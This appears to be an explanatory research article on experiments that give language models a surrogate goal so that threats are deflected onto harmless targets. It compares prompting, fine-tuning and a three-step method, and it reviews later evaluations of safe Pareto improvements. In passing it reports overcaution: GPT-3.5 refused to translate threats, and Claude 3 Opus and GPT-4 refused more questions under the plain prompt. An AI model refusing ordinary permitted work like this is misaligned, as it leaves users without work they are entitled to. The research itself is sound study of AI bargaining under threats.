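| Plain prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Large | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | None detected | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | None detected | About 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

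The plain prompt also changed how models responded to original threats, although it included an instruction not to. The user therefore loses the guarantee in Baumann's design that they will be no worse off if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method both handled pointless threats well, so the models hadn't just learned to give in to every threat. The plain prompt's effects varied between models.

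The small advantage of fine-tuning over the three steps is weak evidence that fine-tuning is the better method. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate the threats when they tried the three steps on it. They got valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios and greyed out those results.

### What a small error would do to deflection

Oesterheld and colleagues note that a true score of 0.001 would correspond to an average difference of about 3 percentage points. How much this difference matters depends on its direction, which is lost in squaring. In the earlier example with a demand of 300, an original threat succeeds with probability 0.6 and is worth 140 to the threatener. The table shows what happens in that example if the model gives in to surrogate threats slightly too rarely or too often.

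| Chance of giving in to the surrogate threat | Threatener's average gain | Target's average payment | Where the threat goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 128 | 171 | Original goal |
| 0.60 | 140 | 180 | Either |
| 0.63 | 152 | 189 | Surrogate |

If the model gives in to surrogate threats 3 points too rarely, threatening the surrogate has to cost the threatener about 72 instead of 100 (a cost ratio of almost 1.4) to remain as attractive as the original threat. If the model gives in 3 points too often, the surrogate still works, but the target pays 9 more on average. Developers who can't eliminate errors of this size should therefore aim for a model that gives in slightly more often to surrogate threats than to original ones, or make the surrogate considerably cheaper to threaten.

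An average can also hide one large failure. A model that reacted perfectly in 100 scenarios and was off by 32 points in the 101st would score about 0.001. A threatener who found that scenario could return to original threats there, or use the surrogate to extract more money, depending on which way the model erred.

### Side effects

The researchers used the 1,216 scenarios in which nobody makes a threat to test non-interference. Each scenario offers one action that would save the money and one that wouldn't. In 266 of them, someone intends to burn money, often as performance art. In the other 950, money might burn by accident.

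The three-step method changed the models' choices least. Unless the model wrongly detects a surrogate threat, it answers the original text with its usual instructions, so the method should have no effect. The detection prompt is deliberately narrow, which helps avoid false alarms. It covers only banknotes that belong to the threatener, so it would miss a threat to smash the threatener's own jewellery.

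Fine-tuning gave the best match on threats but caused a larger side effect than the plain prompt with written reasoning. Its shift of about 9 points is close to the 10 points that Oesterheld and colleagues imagine would be unacceptable in most circumstances. Non-interference requires the surrogate not to change decisions such as whether to put out a fire, so the researchers counted shifts in either direction. Some of these shifts might be harmless or even sensible, since putting out a fire can be a good idea for other reasons. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

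They also checked whether a surrogate goal made the models less capable, using exam questions, competition mathematics and programming problems. Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect. The plain prompt sometimes lowered scores substantially, and the drop didn't depend on how capable the model was. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the prompt, apparently because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did as well as without it.

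In a further test, the models had to say whether they agreed with statements expressing traits such as a desire for power or a willingness to defer to experts. On the 197 statements that every model answered under every method, the surrogate goal changed few or no answers. But the plain prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often. On a test of truthfulness, only the plain prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models.

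### What the experiment leaves open

The results show that developers can make a model react almost equally to original and surrogate threats. They don't show that this would lead anyone to burn money instead of spreading rumours, because no threatener in the experiment chose between the two. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest letting other agents try to extract resources from the model with each kind of threat and comparing how much they get.

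The experiment didn't test credibility either. The three-step method may have an advantage, because its surrogate goal is written in prompts and a short program that a threatener could read. The threatener would still have to check that the target was using the program.

The scenarios make it easier than usual to translate a threat to burn money into the original threat it replaces. Before ScamCo threatens to burn money, David already knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumours, so the model can easily work out which threat to substitute. A real target often wouldn't know this cost and would have to guess.

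The models also had only two options, to give in or refuse. A real business threatened with hostile advertisements could prepare its own campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be, because there is no damage to repair. The researchers built versions in which the threatener argues that burned money should matter to the target, or makes the threat in a calm, aggressive or subtle tone, but their published results don't include these.

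The models are also several generations old. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before they published the paper. The poor result for the plain prompt is probably the least likely to hold for current models, which follow long, complicated instructions better. Better models should also make fewer mistakes in detection and translation, but a model that recognises a harmless threat more easily might also be more likely to resist it. The fresh context would still prevent that in the three-step method.

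### Tests of newer models

Later work has mostly examined whether models understand safe Pareto improvements, rather than whether they can react equally to two kinds of threat. In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports from informal experience that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material. This is weaker evidence than a systematic test. A model that reasons poorly about the subject could still carry out a surrogate goal well, since in the three-step method the model that answers the threat doesn't need to know what a surrogate goal is.

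The agenda includes tests for several kinds of failure. A model might recommend a commitment that rules out safe Pareto improvements later, or fail to suggest one where it would clearly help. It might also misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, reason badly about what the other side wants, or be too confident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how much researchers can learn about future models from current ones.

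According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), by the middle of the year the group had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). It was also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. The update attributes the slow progress to very limited staff capacity and doesn't list a repeat of the burned-money experiment. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which failures are clear enough to count.

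Researchers repeating the experiment with newer models might first have to find threats that the models sometimes give in to. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents pressure one another, models that rejected a request despite a threat wrote in 77% of cases that the threat did not affect their assessment. A model that refuses every original threat can match that reaction by refusing every surrogate threat too, so the experiment would not show whether it can reproduce a more complicated pattern.
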